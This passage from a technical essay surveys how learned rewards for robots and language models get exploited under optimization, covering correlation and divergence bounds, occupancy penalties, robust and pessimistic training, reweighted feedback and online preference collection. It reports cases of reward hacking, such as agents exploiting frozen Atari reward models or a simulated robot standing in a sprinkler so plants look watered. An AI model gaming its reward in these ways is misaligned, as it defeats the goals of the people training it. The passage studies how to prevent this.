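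Better representation alignment can therefore widen the safe region if it raises $r$. Laidlaw and colleagues show that a learned reward whose mean squared error is a fraction $\epsilon$ of the true reward's variance has a correlation of at least $1-\epsilon$ with the true reward. But we can't use the correlations of about 0.6 that Tian and colleagues report for RAPL directly in the formula, because they are rank correlations over a different pool of videos.

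### The worked example again

The invented example for the exponential tilt started with 10% successes, 1% convincing failures and 89% plain failures. If the true reward is 1 for a success and 0 for anything else, its correlation with the learned reward is 0.91. Here is what the bound guarantees as optimization gets harder, in percentage points of success:

| Inverse temperature | Divergence | Guaranteed change | Actual change |
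|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | +12 | +16 |
| 5 | 5 | +39 | +48 |
| 7 | 10 | +47 | +55 |
| 10 | 20 | +43 | +47 |
| 20 | 71 | +5 | +5 |
| No limit | 99 | −10 | −10 |

The guarantee is highest at an inverse temperature between 7 and 8, close to where true success peaks. This is a surprisingly good result, because an engineer who knew only the correlation, and not which rollouts were the convincing failures, could have used the guarantee to choose about the right inverse temperature.

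### Outside the support

The feeding task shows what happens when the support condition fails. In front of the patient's face, the learned reward that Tien and colleagues diagnosed is essentially the same function as the true one. If an initial policy never moved the spoon past the mouth, the correlation would be 1. The theorem would still not apply to a policy that moves the spoon behind the head, and improving alignment on the initial policy's states would not change that.

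Many robot policies give some probability to every motion, so the condition formally holds, and whether the guarantee is useful depends on the size of the divergence. For the outcome that goes from one in a million to half of the occupancy, a learned gain of one standard deviation gives a positive bound only if the correlation is above 0.999998.

### Harmless errors and costly ones

Errors that no policy can exploit also affect the correlation. In an example adapted from Laidlaw and colleagues, the object starts out of the robot's reach in a third of runs. The true reward is then 0 whatever the robot does, but a shadow lowers the learned reward to −1. In the other runs, a good route earns 1 under both rewards, and a bad route earns −1 under the true reward and 0 under the learned one.

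An initial policy that picks each route half the time gives $r=0.5$. Always taking the good route raises the true reward by 0.82 standard deviations, but the bound only guarantees that this reward won't fall by more than 0.60. No other policy gets a positive guarantee either. If the encoder ignored the shadow and the learned reward in those runs were 0.5, the learned reward would be a straight-line function of the true one and $r$ would be 1. The best policy is the same in both cases, but we can prove that it is an improvement only with the second reward, which alignment provides.

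In the drawer task, $r$ depends heavily on which failures the owner penalizes. The average scores that Luo and colleagues report for each outcome imply a ceiling on Robometer's correlation with the true reward under the initial policy. If a success is worth 1 and every failure 0, $r$ is at most about 0.70. If the owner also subtracts a point for opening the wrong drawer, $r$ is at most about 0.12, and the bound guarantees almost nothing. Under this second scoring, training on Robometer slightly lowered the average true reward, from 0.031 to 0.024, although the success rate rose. Staying nearer to the initial policy, like stopping early, would only have slowed this decline.

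### Why limiting each action is not enough

Most fine-tuning methods that keep a policy close to its starting point, including direct preference optimization, penalise changes in its action probabilities, which are easy to compute. Laidlaw and colleagues show that the divergence between action distributions equals the divergence between occupancy measures for a chatbot that gives one reply to one prompt. The two divergences can be very different for a robot.

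Suppose that at each step a robot has a 1% chance of nudging an object into a corner where it can't retrieve it, and training raises this chance to 2%. The KL divergence between the old and new action probabilities is about 0.004 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the share of the occupancy with the object stuck rises from about 50% to 66%. If the task is ten times longer, with chances of 0.1% and 0.2% and a discount factor of 0.999, the divergence per step is a tenth as large, but that share rises by almost the same amount.

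The insulin policy's reward included the cost of insulin, so each dose was slightly low, and the shortfalls added up because glucose carries over from one moment to the next. An action penalty compares each dose with the initial policy's dose at the same glucose level, so it doesn't measure whether the level itself has become dangerous.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that a different penalty of the same kind can't fix this. Their result covers a broad family of divergences between action distributions, including KL and chi-squared, with any increasing scaling. For each one, there is an environment and a correlated reward in which some policy raises the penalised score but lowers the true reward.

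### Experiments without cameras

To use the bound in training, Laidlaw and colleagues maximise

$$J(\pi) - \lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}, \qquad \lambda = \sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}.$$

They call the method Occupancy-Regularized Policy Optimization (ORPO). Nobody can compute the divergence exactly in a large environment, so they train a second network to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the initial policy's. Its output estimates how much more frequent each state and action has become, and the method subtracts a corresponding penalty from the reward. They retrain this network as the policy changes, whereas Tien and colleagues used a fixed classifier for their penalty, which failed.

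They tested it on the traffic and diabetes simulators, a simulated pandemic in which the policy sets lockdown levels, and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes them all look watered. The figures are median true rewards over five training runs, where higher is better, with traffic and glucose in thousands:

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes |
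|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Learned or proxy reward, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
| With KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 |
| With chi-squared penalty on occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every policy collapsed. The occupancy penalty prevented this and did better than the action penalty in all four tasks, most clearly in glucose, where the action penalty gave no improvement. The occupancy penalty achieved about 85% of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose but only 11% in the pandemic task. In the tomato task, its policy beat the one trained on the true reward, presumably because that training hadn't found the best policy. In a fifth task, fine-tuning a language model, a chi-squared penalty also did slightly better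 than the usual KL penalty, with a true reward of 16.94 compared with 16.81.

These figures are for the best penalty strength in each row, which Laidlaw and colleagues chose using the true reward. In traffic, a penalty a quarter as strong as the best one gave −54 thousand, nearly as bad as no penalty. In glucose, the strongest penalty they tried is the strongest the formula can prescribe, and it left the policy at −113 thousand, well below the initial policy. An exact solution should not fall below the initial policy, so the approximations probably caused the drop. One of them is a cap on the penalty. Training crashed without the cap, but making it ten times larger or smaller changed little.

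None of the tasks involved a robot that learns its reward from camera images. Applying the guarantee to an encoder like RAPL's would first require measuring both $r$ and the divergence.

### When good behaviour is far away

The pandemic result suggests that staying close to the initial policy sacrifices a lot of performance when that policy is poor. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, examined this in four grid worlds, each with a flawed reward. They compared a safe policy, a policy that exploits the flaw, and a good policy trained on the true reward. They asked whether a penalty for deviating from the safe policy, at any strength, would rank the good policy above the other two.

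Suppose, for illustration, that the safe policy scores 1 at a distance of 0, the good one scores 3 at a distance of 4, and the exploiting one scores 10 at a distance of 5. The good policy beats the safe one only if the penalty per unit of distance is below 0.5, and it beats the exploiting one only if the penalty is above 7, so no penalty strength lets it beat both. In one version of the test, no suitable strength existed in any of the ten training runs in three of the four worlds, while one always existed in the fourth. In the other version, a suitable strength existed in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the world and the divergence.

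Opryshko and colleagues propose a method that filters the robot's experience instead of limiting how far the policy can move. Before the robot learns from a surprising experience, it forecasts the policy that would result with and without that experience, scores both with its current estimate of the reward, and discards the experience if learning from it would lower the score. This did about as well as training on the true reward in all seven of their tasks. The method needs starting data free of exploits, and its guarantee assumes that the reward estimate is accurate for both forecast policies, so it too depends on the estimate agreeing with the true reward where the policy is heading.

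### Preparing for every reward with the same correlation

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, start from the fact that many different true rewards have the same correlation with the learned one. They train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. If $g$ is the gain in learned reward in standard deviations, they show that the worst possible change in true reward is

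$$r\,g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}.$$

The new formula is positive in exactly the same cases as the earlier bound, when $g^2 > (1-r^2)\chi^2$. The limits of 5.3 and 50 are therefore the best possible from the correlation and the divergence alone. Within those limits, the new formula can guarantee a larger improvement, such as 0.90 instead of 0.63 when $r=0.9$ and both the gain and the divergence are 1. In states the initial policy never visits, the worst-case reward has no lower limit.

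They also found that ORPO trains its second network too little. In traffic, the resulting policy spent about 0.04% of its time in states that the initial policy had never visited. Training that network more halved this share, and their own method reduced it to zero.

Scores in the next table are in standard deviations of the reward under the initial policy, which is set to 0. The worst cases exclude states that the initial policy never visited.

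| Method | Traffic, actual | Traffic, worst case | Pandemic, actual | Pandemic, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | 16.9 | −19,600 | −1.0 | −5.3 million |
| ORPO, better-trained network | 10.3 | −13,500 | 1.2 | −4.5 million |
| Robust training | 12.7 | −268 | 1.3 | −63 |

Robust training greatly improves the worst case but leaves it below zero in these two tasks and in the glucose and language-model tasks. Liu and colleagues therefore could not guarantee that any of these policies beats the initial one, even though nearly all of them did. The worst case assumes that an adversary picks the true reward, which real owners, not being adversaries, would not do.

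The method also needs a value for $r$, which they chose by trying several and keeping the one with the best worst-case performance. The choice matters a lot. In the tomato world, where the initial policy scores 6.0, robust training scored between 6.7 and 8.2 with $r$ from 0.2 to 0.6, and about 1 or less with every other value they tried.

Liu and colleagues suggest estimating $r$ from a sample of states with known true rewards and using the lower end of the confidence interval. With 150 such states and an estimate of 0.9, the standard formula gives an interval from 0.86 to 0.93, and the limit on the divergence for a one-standard-deviation gain lies between 4.0 and 7.1. But people find ranking videos much easier than assigning numerical rewards to states. Rare failures can also make the estimate badly wrong. In the worked example, a sample of 60 rollouts is more likely than not to miss the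 convincing failures. If it still contains both successes and plain failures, the learned reward separates them perfectly, so the estimated correlation is exactly 1 and the bound would not limit optimization at all.

Knowing more about the true reward makes the worst case less extreme. In a second version of their method, Liu and colleagues assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and the gap between cars, with unknown, nonnegative weights. The worst case over such rewards was +0.20 in traffic and +0.65 in the pandemic task, so the resulting policies were certain to beat the initial one if the assumption held. When Liu and colleagues repeated the calculation with the features of the actual reward, some of which had been missing in training, the worst cases dropped to −0.12 and −0.17.

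## What correct features add when the policy moves away

Liu and colleagues could guarantee an improvement for their traffic and pandemic policies only by assuming that the true reward was a weighted sum of known features. Tuning an encoder to human judgement is an attempt to supply such features, and this is the best argument for representation alignment as a defence against policy-induced shift. A reward built on the right features can stay accurate even in situations that never occurred before, whereas a bound based on correlation and chi-squared divergence weakens as the policy moves into situations that used to be rare.

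A reward class is well-specified if it contains the true reward. In the forbidden-zone task, suppose the encoder turns each image into two numbers: the object's distance from the goal, and a 1 or a 0 for whether the object is too close to the zone. The true reward is −1 times the distance plus −2 times the zone number, so the class of weighted sums of these two numbers contains it. The owner's answers only have to determine the two weights. Suppose the fitted weights are −1.1 and −1.9, and a new image shows the object in a far corner of the counter, lit by a lamp nobody had switched on before. If the object is three units from the goal and not too close to the zone, the fitted reward is −3.3 and the true reward is −3.0. The size of the error depends on the feature values, not on how unusual the image is.

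This only works if the encoder computes both numbers correctly on every image the policy reaches. Agreement on the alignment data can't establish that it does. The features must also have the right form. In the feeding task, the true reward is a multiple of $|x|$, but no multiple of $x$ equals it on both sides of the mouth.

### Coverage in feature space

If both conditions hold, the data only have to vary enough in each direction of the feature space, and don't have to include every kind of image. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) makes this precise for rewards of the form $r_\theta(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$, where the $d$ features $\phi$ are known and fixed.

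For comparison $i$, let $z_i$ be the difference between the features of the two options. Let $\theta^*$ be the true weights and $\hat\theta$ the weights that make the recorded answers most probable under the Bradley-Terry model. The matrix

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n z_i z_i^\top$$

records how much the features differed within the $n$ compared pairs. If $\Sigma$ is invertible, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

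$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top\,\Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)}\ \le\ \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = C\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{\kappa^2 n}},$$

where $C$ is a fixed constant and $\kappa$ depends on how large rewards can be. The left side is the root-mean-square error of the predicted reward differences over the compared pairs, so the formula only limits the error on the data.

To extend it to a pair that nobody compared, let $v$ be the difference between the features of that pair. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

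$$\big|(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top v\big| = \big|\big(\Sigma^{1/2}(\hat\theta-\theta^*)\big)^\top\big(\Sigma^{-1/2}v\big)\big| \le \varepsilon\,\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}.$$

The square root on the right measures how poorly the data cover the direction $v$.

Suppose the distance feature has a variance of 1 in the data, the zone feature has a variance of 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. Then $\Sigma^{-1}$ has 1 and 100 on its diagonal. The square root is 1 for a unit move along the distance feature and 10 for a unit move along the zone feature, so the error bound is ten times as large for the zone move. If $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the reward difference between two states that differ only in whether they are inside the zone could be wrong by one point. That is half the true penalty, so the learned reward would still be lower inside the zone. If $\varepsilon = 0.3$, the error could be three points,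 and the learned reward might be higher inside the zone.

Since the zone number is 0 or 1, a variance of 0.01 means that the two options differ on it in one pair out of a hundred. Among 150 comparisons, we would expect one or two such pairs, and there is a 22% chance of none, in which case $\Sigma$ is not invertible and there is no bound. An engineer could make the zone weight as accurate as the distance weight was by collecting a hundred times as many comparisons of the same kind. Showing the owner pairs in which only one of the two options enters the zone would take far fewer comparisons.

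Each feature needs to vary without being strongly correlated with the others. If two features each have a variance of 1 but a correlation of 0.98, the bound for a unit move that raises one and lowers the other is about ten times the bound for a unit move that raises both. The robot that learned about boxes from a large red one and a small blue one had an extreme form of this problem, because colour and size were perfectly correlated.

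A bound on the error also gives a bound on the loss in true reward. Let $\Phi(\pi)$ be the average features under policy $\pi$, so that its average learned reward is $\hat\theta^\top\Phi(\pi)$. If $\hat\pi$ is the best policy under the learned reward and $\pi^*$ the best under the true one, then

$$J^*(\pi^*) - J^*(\hat\pi) \le (\theta^*-\hat\theta)^\top\big(\Phi(\pi^*)-\Phi(\hat\pi)\big) \le \varepsilon\sqrt{v^\top\Sigma^{-1}v}, \qquad v = \Phi(\pi^*)-\Phi(\hat\pi).$$

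This bound does not depend on how often the initial policy visited a state. Even if a very rare situation grows to half of the occupancy, the loss can be small as long as the situation's features have ordinary values.

The bound also implies that the number of human comparisons needed for a given $\varepsilon$ grows roughly in proportion to the embedding's length $d$. A reward on 32 numbers therefore needs about a sixteenth as many comparisons as a reward on ResNet-18's 512, if the constants are the same. They may differ, especially $\kappa$, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve at the largest reward the theory allows. When one option is far better than the other, nearly everyone picks it, so the answer gives little information about the size of the gap. Raising the largest reward from 1 to 5 makes the bound about 30 times looser. The bound can be very loose for whole runs, because their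 rewards add up over many steps.

None of this applies to RAPL as it stands, because Tian and colleagues used their 150 triplets to tune the features themselves, and the transport reward is not a weighted sum of the embedding. But one could freeze a tuned encoder and fit a weighted sum of its features to new comparisons.

### Pessimism about poorly covered directions

The bound on the loss depends on where the trained policy ends up. Zhu and colleagues prove that this is a real problem by constructing a choice among four actions where the policy that maximises the fitted reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons the data contain.

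Suppose only one comparison in a dataset of any size involves a certain feature, and the better option is ahead by one unit of reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the person picks the worse option about 27% of the time. When that happens, the fitted weight has the wrong sign, and since no other answer contradicts it, it becomes as large as the fitting method allows. A policy that maximises the fitted reward will pursue this feature, and more comparisons of other features don't correct the weight.

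Their remedy is to judge each policy by the worst reward that is still consistent with the data. For a reference feature vector $v_0$, the policy maximises

$$\hat\theta^\top\big(\Phi(\pi)-v_0\big) - \varepsilon\sqrt{\big(\Phi(\pi)-v_0\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\Phi(\pi)-v_0\big)}.$$

The reference is needed because comparisons show only the differences between options. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the feature vector that appears most often in the data as the reference.

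This example again uses variances of 1 and 0.01, with $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and, for simplicity, fitted weights of 1 and 1. A familiar route has features (1, 0) relative to the reference, and an unfamiliar one has (0.5, 1). The fitted reward is higher for the unfamiliar route, at 1.5 versus 1. Deducting 0.1 from the familiar route and 1.0 from the unfamiliar one gives pessimistic scores of 0.9 and 0.5. The robot therefore takes the familiar route. This caution is reasonable because the data are compatible with a true weight of only 0.1 on the second feature, which would make the unfamiliar route worth 0.6.

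With high probability, a policy's pessimistic score is no higher than its true reward relative to the reference, and no more than twice the deduction below it. The chosen policy has the highest pessimistic score, so its loss is at most twice the deduction for the best policy, or 0.2 if the familiar route is the best one. The data therefore need to cover only the good behaviour, not every bad behaviour that training might discover. This is encouraging for robots, because people can usually demonstrate good behaviour, and an engineer can include the demonstrations in the comparisons. The same argument bounds the loss relative to any other well-covered policy.

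Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this guarantee by more than a constant factor in the worst case. In a simulation of their four-action example with 10 to 500 comparisons, the weights converged in the sense of the first bound, but the policy that maximised the fitted reward still performed poorly. The pessimistic policy's loss shrank toward zero.

This is harder to use on a robot, because calculating $\Phi(\pi)$ for an untried policy requires a model of the environment, which Zhu and colleagues assume they have when actions affect later states. Their algorithm also can't run directly on a neural network reward. They suggest substitutes, such as a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and say their analysis gives a reason for such penalties. That justification is only partial, because the penalty restricts moves along well-covered features as much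 as poorly covered ones.

Pessimism also can't correct for a missing feature. If the encoder doesn't capture the shine of spilled coffee, the spill has the same features as the demonstration, so it gets the same small deduction. The true reward is then no longer a function of the features, so the reward class is not well-specified and neither guarantee holds.

### Correcting a reward that can't be right everywhere

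Ackermann and colleagues study this case for language models. When the reward class is not well specified, the best available reward depends on the policy. In the feeding task, the weight in the best multiple of $x$ is positive in front of the mouth and negative behind it, so even unlimited data from one side give the wrong reward for the other.

Their correction refits the reward to the old comparisons but gives more weight to those that resemble the new policy's behaviour. Let $\pi_0$ be the initial policy and $\pi$ the current one, and let $a$ and $a'$ be two replies to the prompt $s$. The comparison gets the weight

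$$w = \frac{\pi(a\mid s)\,\pi(a'\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)\,\pi_0(a'\mid s)}.$$

If both replies in a pair have become three times as likely, the pair gets a weight of 9. If one has become three times as likely and the other a third as likely, the weight is 1. With these weights, the average loss over the old data has the same expected value as the ordinary loss over fresh comparisons from the new policy, without anyone collecting new labels.

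The price is a larger sampling error. Let $W$ be the largest weight, $N$ the number of comparisons and $C_\ell$ the largest possible loss on one comparison. Let $\mathfrak{R}_N$ measure how flexible the reward class is, a quantity that normally shrinks as $N$ grows. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the refitted reward's expected loss under the new policy exceeds the lowest loss possible in that class by at most

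$$4W\,\mathfrak{R}_N + W C_\ell\sqrt{\frac{2}{N}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}.$$

With 10,000 comparisons, $\delta = 0.05$ and a largest loss of 1, the second term is about 0.03 for $W=1$ and 2.7 for $W=100$. A value above 1 is uninformative because the loss can't exceed 1. If the weight is a hundred times larger, keeping this term the same takes ten thousand times as many comparisons. Even unlimited data yields only the best reward function in the class for the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues also note that repeated correction does not necessarily lead to the optimal policy.

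The idea worked in a small experiment. The policy picks a point in a square, and the true reward has many peaks. The reward network has four hidden units, too few to represent every peak. Under standard training, the policy's true reward rose at first and then fell. With the corrected reward, the policy came close to the best point in three rounds.

Ackermann and colleagues also tested small language models from the Pythia and Qwen families. They used a large reward model in place of a human judge and measured how often it scored the policy's reply higher than a reference reply.

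| Model and task | Initial policy | Standard training | Corrected, three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, summaries | 18% | 63% | 74% |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | 28% | 47% | 75% |
| Pythia 6.9B, summaries | 28% | 65% | 80% |
| Qwen 1.5B, summaries | 32% | 81% | 90% |
| Pythia 1B, chat | 13% | 21% | 25% |
| Qwen 1.5B, chat | 39% | 66% | 70% |

The full method clearly helps with summaries, though the 28-point gain for Pythia 2.8B partly reflects an unusually weak result for standard training. It is much less clear that the weights are responsible. They vary so much that Ackermann and colleagues raised them to the power 0.001, after which a pair that has become a million times more likely counts only 1.4% more. Their method also resets the reference for the KL penalty after each round. In a comparison with one training run per method, standard training reached 59.6%, resetting the reference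 alone reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% with two rounds and 71.7% with three. Most of the gain therefore came from the new reference, and the rest is small enough that it could be luck.

### Why robots make the correction harder

Importance weights are defined only if the old policy could have produced everything the new one does. Language models meet this condition because they give every possible reply some probability. Their probabilities can also be computed directly, so the ratio between the new and old policies' probabilities is exact.

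A robot's data often don't include these probabilities. RAPL's simulated queries did not come from an initial policy, so the ratio has no denominator. The real-arm queries did, but a diffusion policy doesn't directly give the probability of each motion. An engineer could train a classifier on images to estimate the ratio, but the classifier would be another learned score with its own errors.

Even when the probabilities are available, the ratios can be hopeless. Suppose each of an arm's seven motors gets its command from a bell curve, and training moves the centre of every curve by one standard deviation. The new policy's most typical action is then about 33 times as likely as before. Over 50 steps, the ratio is about $10^{76}$. (Long replies have the same problem, which is why Ackermann and colleagues flattened the weights so drastically.)

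Reweighting also can't create missing examples. If no recorded run moved the spoon behind the head, there is no such run to weight more heavily, even if the old policy could have produced one.

### When the feature has to be learned

Zhu and colleagues take the features as given, but representation alignment has to find them. Higuchi and colleagues analyse mathematically both finding the features and using them, in a simple setting called a single-index model. Each situation is a list of $d$ numbers drawn independently from a bell curve, and the true reward is an unknown function of a single weighted combination of them. In the kitchen, that combination might be how close the object is to the zone, among hundreds of other measurements.

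A network with one hidden layer is first trained to find the hidden direction. Training weights examples exponentially by reward, as the tilted policy would. If this weighting is below a threshold that does not depend on $d$, a fixed fraction of the neurons align with the hidden direction. Under stronger weighting, a few misleading high-reward examples could dominate training before the network has found it.

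Training then freezes these directions and fits the curve, much as RAPL freezes its encoder. Higuchi and colleagues bound how far the resulting policy's true reward falls short of a target policy's. Let $\lambda$ again be the inverse temperature. If the reward has an ordinary rounded peak, an ideal policy with a large $\lambda$ falls about $1/(2\lambda)$ short of the maximum, so harder optimization helps. But the bound on the reward lost to an imperfect fit grows with $\lambda$. The part due to the network's limits and imperfectly recovered directions grows as $\lambda^{1.75}$. The part due to limited data grows as $\lambda^{1.375}$ and shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of examples, so keeping it constant when $\lambda$ doubles takes about 45 times as many examples. Both parts also contain a coverage factor that can worsen as $\lambda$ grows.

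This leaves a limited range of usable $\lambda$. Suppose the total shortfall were $1/(2\lambda) + 0.0001\,\lambda^{1.75}$, where the constant 0.0001 is invented for illustration. The shortfall would be 0.102 at $\lambda=5$, 0.056 at 10, 0.044 at 20 and 0.076 at 40. An engineer who can tolerate a shortfall of 0.06 could use 10 or 20 but not 5 or 40.

These growth rates are for an idealised fit in which each example's weight comes from its own measured reward. Taking the weights from an earlier, imperfect reward model is more realistic, but it shrinks the usable range. If the network's directions span ten dimensions, the general upper bound allows the part due to the network's limits to grow as $\lambda^6$, so doubling $\lambda$ could multiply it by 64. The actual growth may be much slower.

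The result supports alignment, since the bound on the policy's reward depends on recovering the right feature. But the setting is favorable. The inputs follow a bell curve that varies equally in every direction, so the data always cover the hidden feature, unlike the data that lacked coverage of the zone. The labels are noisy measurements of the reward rather than comparisons. The analysis also restricts the policy to a fixed radius in the directions that affect the reward, which would rule out an arm that spins fifty times faster than any in the data.

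### Human-aligned vision models on unfamiliar images

All these bounds assume that the encoder computes its features correctly on new images. Human alignment may make this more likely, and the evidence from ordinary image recognition is fairly encouraging.

Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared the five models that agreed most with people, out of their 491, with the five that agreed least and the five closest to the average. The accuracies below use agreement on triplets:

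| Agreement with people | Photos that fool most classifiers | Paintings, toys and other renditions | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 45% | 54% | 40% |
| Average | 18% | 42% | 30% |
| Lowest | 30% | 50% | 37% |

The most aligned models did best on all three sets, but the least aligned models beat those with average alignment. Raising a model's alignment from low to average could therefore make it less accurate. Across all the models, accuracy on these sets correlated only weakly (0.11 to 0.24) with how far a model's alignment was from the average in either direction. The models also differed in architecture and training, so the comparison can't show that alignment caused the differences in accuracy.

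Alignment also predicted performance less well on images unlike those used to measure it. Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured alignment on photographs of natural scenes and objects, then tested how well the models learned new categories from a few examples. The relationship between alignment and learning was strongest for photographs, weaker for greyscale pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits. A robot could face the same problem, because practice can lead it to images unlike any in the alignment data.

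*Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* offers better evidence about cause, because it compares the same networks before and after alignment. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted a large vision model to human odd-one-out choices among three images, used it to make ten million more such choices, and fine-tuned smaller models on them. Every model became more accurate on four tests in which the training and test images came from different subgroups of the same categories. For example, a network might learn "dog" from terriers and then have to recognise hounds. Every model also improved on photographs that fool most classifiers, by up to 9.5 percentage points. When the models had to learn a task from one example per category, they improved in 32 of 40 cases.

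Some of this could come from copying a larger model rather than from the human choices. To test this, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure without first fitting the larger model to the human choices. Copying alone raised one standard classifier's agreement with people on broad categories from 36% to 56%, and including the human choices raised it to 68%. *Monkey upload* reports that earlier attempts to align networks with recordings from the macaque visual cortex mostly found better resistance to adversarial attacks and common image corruptions.

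These tests are still easier on an encoder than policy training is. Even the hardest photographs had fooled other classifiers, whereas training tends to steer a policy toward the errors of the particular encoder used to compute its reward. Sucholutsky and Griffiths describe choosing adversarial examples as choosing the objects on which a model and a person disagree most. Training a policy is closer to that than to drawing a new sample of sketches.

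Making overestimates rarer can help much less than making them smaller. Suppose alignment halves the share of situations that the reward badly overrates, from 2% to 1%. This halves the number of errors on a fixed test set, but in the toy model that Dandapanthula and colleagues analysed, it allows only 18% more optimization before overrated outcomes make up half of the tilted distribution. Halving the size of the overestimates would double the amount of optimization allowed. Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to how hard one can safely optimize, because it counts errors without measuring how much a reward built on the same encoder would overrate them.

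## Collecting human feedback on the states the policy reaches

All of these bounds assume a fixed set of human answers, but the owner can keep answering after practice begins. If the new policy takes the robot to situations that the first videos didn't show, the owner can rank videos of those situations too, and an engineer can tune the encoder again. The alignment data then aren't fixed, so the first premise of the argument no longer holds.

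### One round at a time

Tian and colleagues describe RAPL as an offline fine-tuning method and leave online updating to future work. The steps below adapt to RAPL a protocol from Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*:

1. The owner ranks videos of the initial policy, and the engineer tunes the encoder on those rankings.
2. The robot trains on the resulting reward for a limited number of steps.
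3. The engineer records the new policy and draws triplets from the new videos, the old ones and the demonstrations.
4. The owner ranks these triplets, which join all the earlier ones.
5. The engineer tunes the encoder on the whole collection, recomputes the reward and returns to step 2.

In the Atari version, the reward model started with 500 comparisons and received up to 6,300 more during training, with fewer in each later round.

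The loop can work because optimization makes a reward's mistakes more common and so easier to find. In the worked example for the exponential tilt, a sample of 60 rollouts from the initial policy had a 55% chance of containing none of the convincing failures. That chance falls to 9% at an inverse temperature of 2 and to below one in ten thousand at 5. Reweighting old comparisons, as Ackermann and colleagues do, requires no new labels but lacks this advantage.

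The encoder must also be able to learn from the failure once someone has seen it. In the coffee example, training had reduced the weight on the counter's shine to zero. A ranking that puts a spill last would raise that weight again, because the outputs of ResNet-18 still encode the shine. But a lamp also makes the counter shine, which the owner doesn't mind, so the encoder needs a feature that distinguishes a puddle from a reflection. If the fixed layers don't compute one, more rankings won't help, and the engineer has to train more of the network or add a camera.

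### A check on recent policies

A bound proved before training covers every policy that meets its conditions, including policies that nobody has trained yet. The loop offers less, but it asks for much weaker assumptions. Let $\pi_k$ be the policy after round $k$, and let $\varepsilon_k$ be the average absolute difference between the learned and true rewards in the states it visits. If the reward stays fixed during the next round, then

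$$J^*(\pi_{k+1}) - J^*(\pi_k) \ \ge\ J(\pi_{k+1}) - J(\pi_k) - \varepsilon_k - \varepsilon_{k+1},$$

because each policy's average learned reward is within its own $\varepsilon$ of its average true reward. Suppose the learned reward rises by 0.10 and the errors are 0.02 and 0.03. The true reward has then risen by at least 0.05, however wrong the learned reward may be elsewhere.

Nobody can measure $\varepsilon_{k+1}$ until the new policy has run, and estimating it from the size of the step can't show that the true reward rose. Suppose both rewards lie between 0 and 1, and no set of states has gained or lost more than a share $v$ of the occupancy. Then $\varepsilon_{k+1}$ is at most $\varepsilon_k + v$. The gain in learned reward is also at most $v$, so with this estimate the right side is never positive. Small steps do limit the damage, since the true reward can't fall by more than $v$ in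 one round, but someone has to look at the new policy to find out whether it rose.

Rankings don't supply numerical errors, so the owner would probably grade a sample of each new policy's runs as good or bad. Sixty independent runs without a failure would show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below about 5%. At the start of every round, engineers could also repeat the check that Luo and colleagues run before training.

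Between checks, the policy can exploit the current reward. This is harmless in a simulator, but a real arm could spill the coffee many times before anyone ranks a video of it. Checking more often reduces this risk but interrupts the owner more.

### Frozen and updated rewards in Atari

In 2017, Christiano and colleagues compared making preference queries throughout training with making them all at the beginning. In both cases, a program answered the queries using the true reward, usually 700 queries for a simulated robot and 5,500 for an Atari game.

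Querying humans only early in training gave poor results. Christiano and colleagues attributed this to the changing occupancy distribution, which left the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. Maximising that part led to bizarre behaviour. In the table-tennis game Pong, for example, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it played extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence of events.

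This was an extreme case of a fixed data set, because clips of an untrained agent show almost no competent play. RAPL's simulated pool was much better.

In a more favorable test of a frozen reward model, Ibarz and colleagues first trained agents on nine Atari games with a reward model that they updated throughout, so its comparisons covered play at every stage of learning. They then froze the model from the most successful run and used it to train a new agent from scratch. The new agent did not do significantly better than the agents trained with updates in any of the games. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye it did much worse, and its predicted reward rose sharply while its actual score fell sharply.

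In these three games, one agent had already reached a good score with the same reward model. Presumably the comparisons had corrected the loopholes that the first agent found, and the second agent learned differently and found others. A reward that worked for one policy may therefore not work for the next policy trained on it, even on the same task.

Ibarz and colleagues found persistent reward hacking only when the feedback was frozen. When it was updated, the true score still fell temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially if the labels were noisy. Most of the labels came from a program with access to the game's reward, so these results show how the loop performs when labels are unusually reliable.

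### Asking about behaviour before it happens

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, tried to find a reward's mistakes before any policy acts on them. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a model of how the world responds to actions, using recordings of random behaviour. It then invents a trajectory $\tau$ by maximising

$$Q(\tau) + \lambda \log p(\tau),$$

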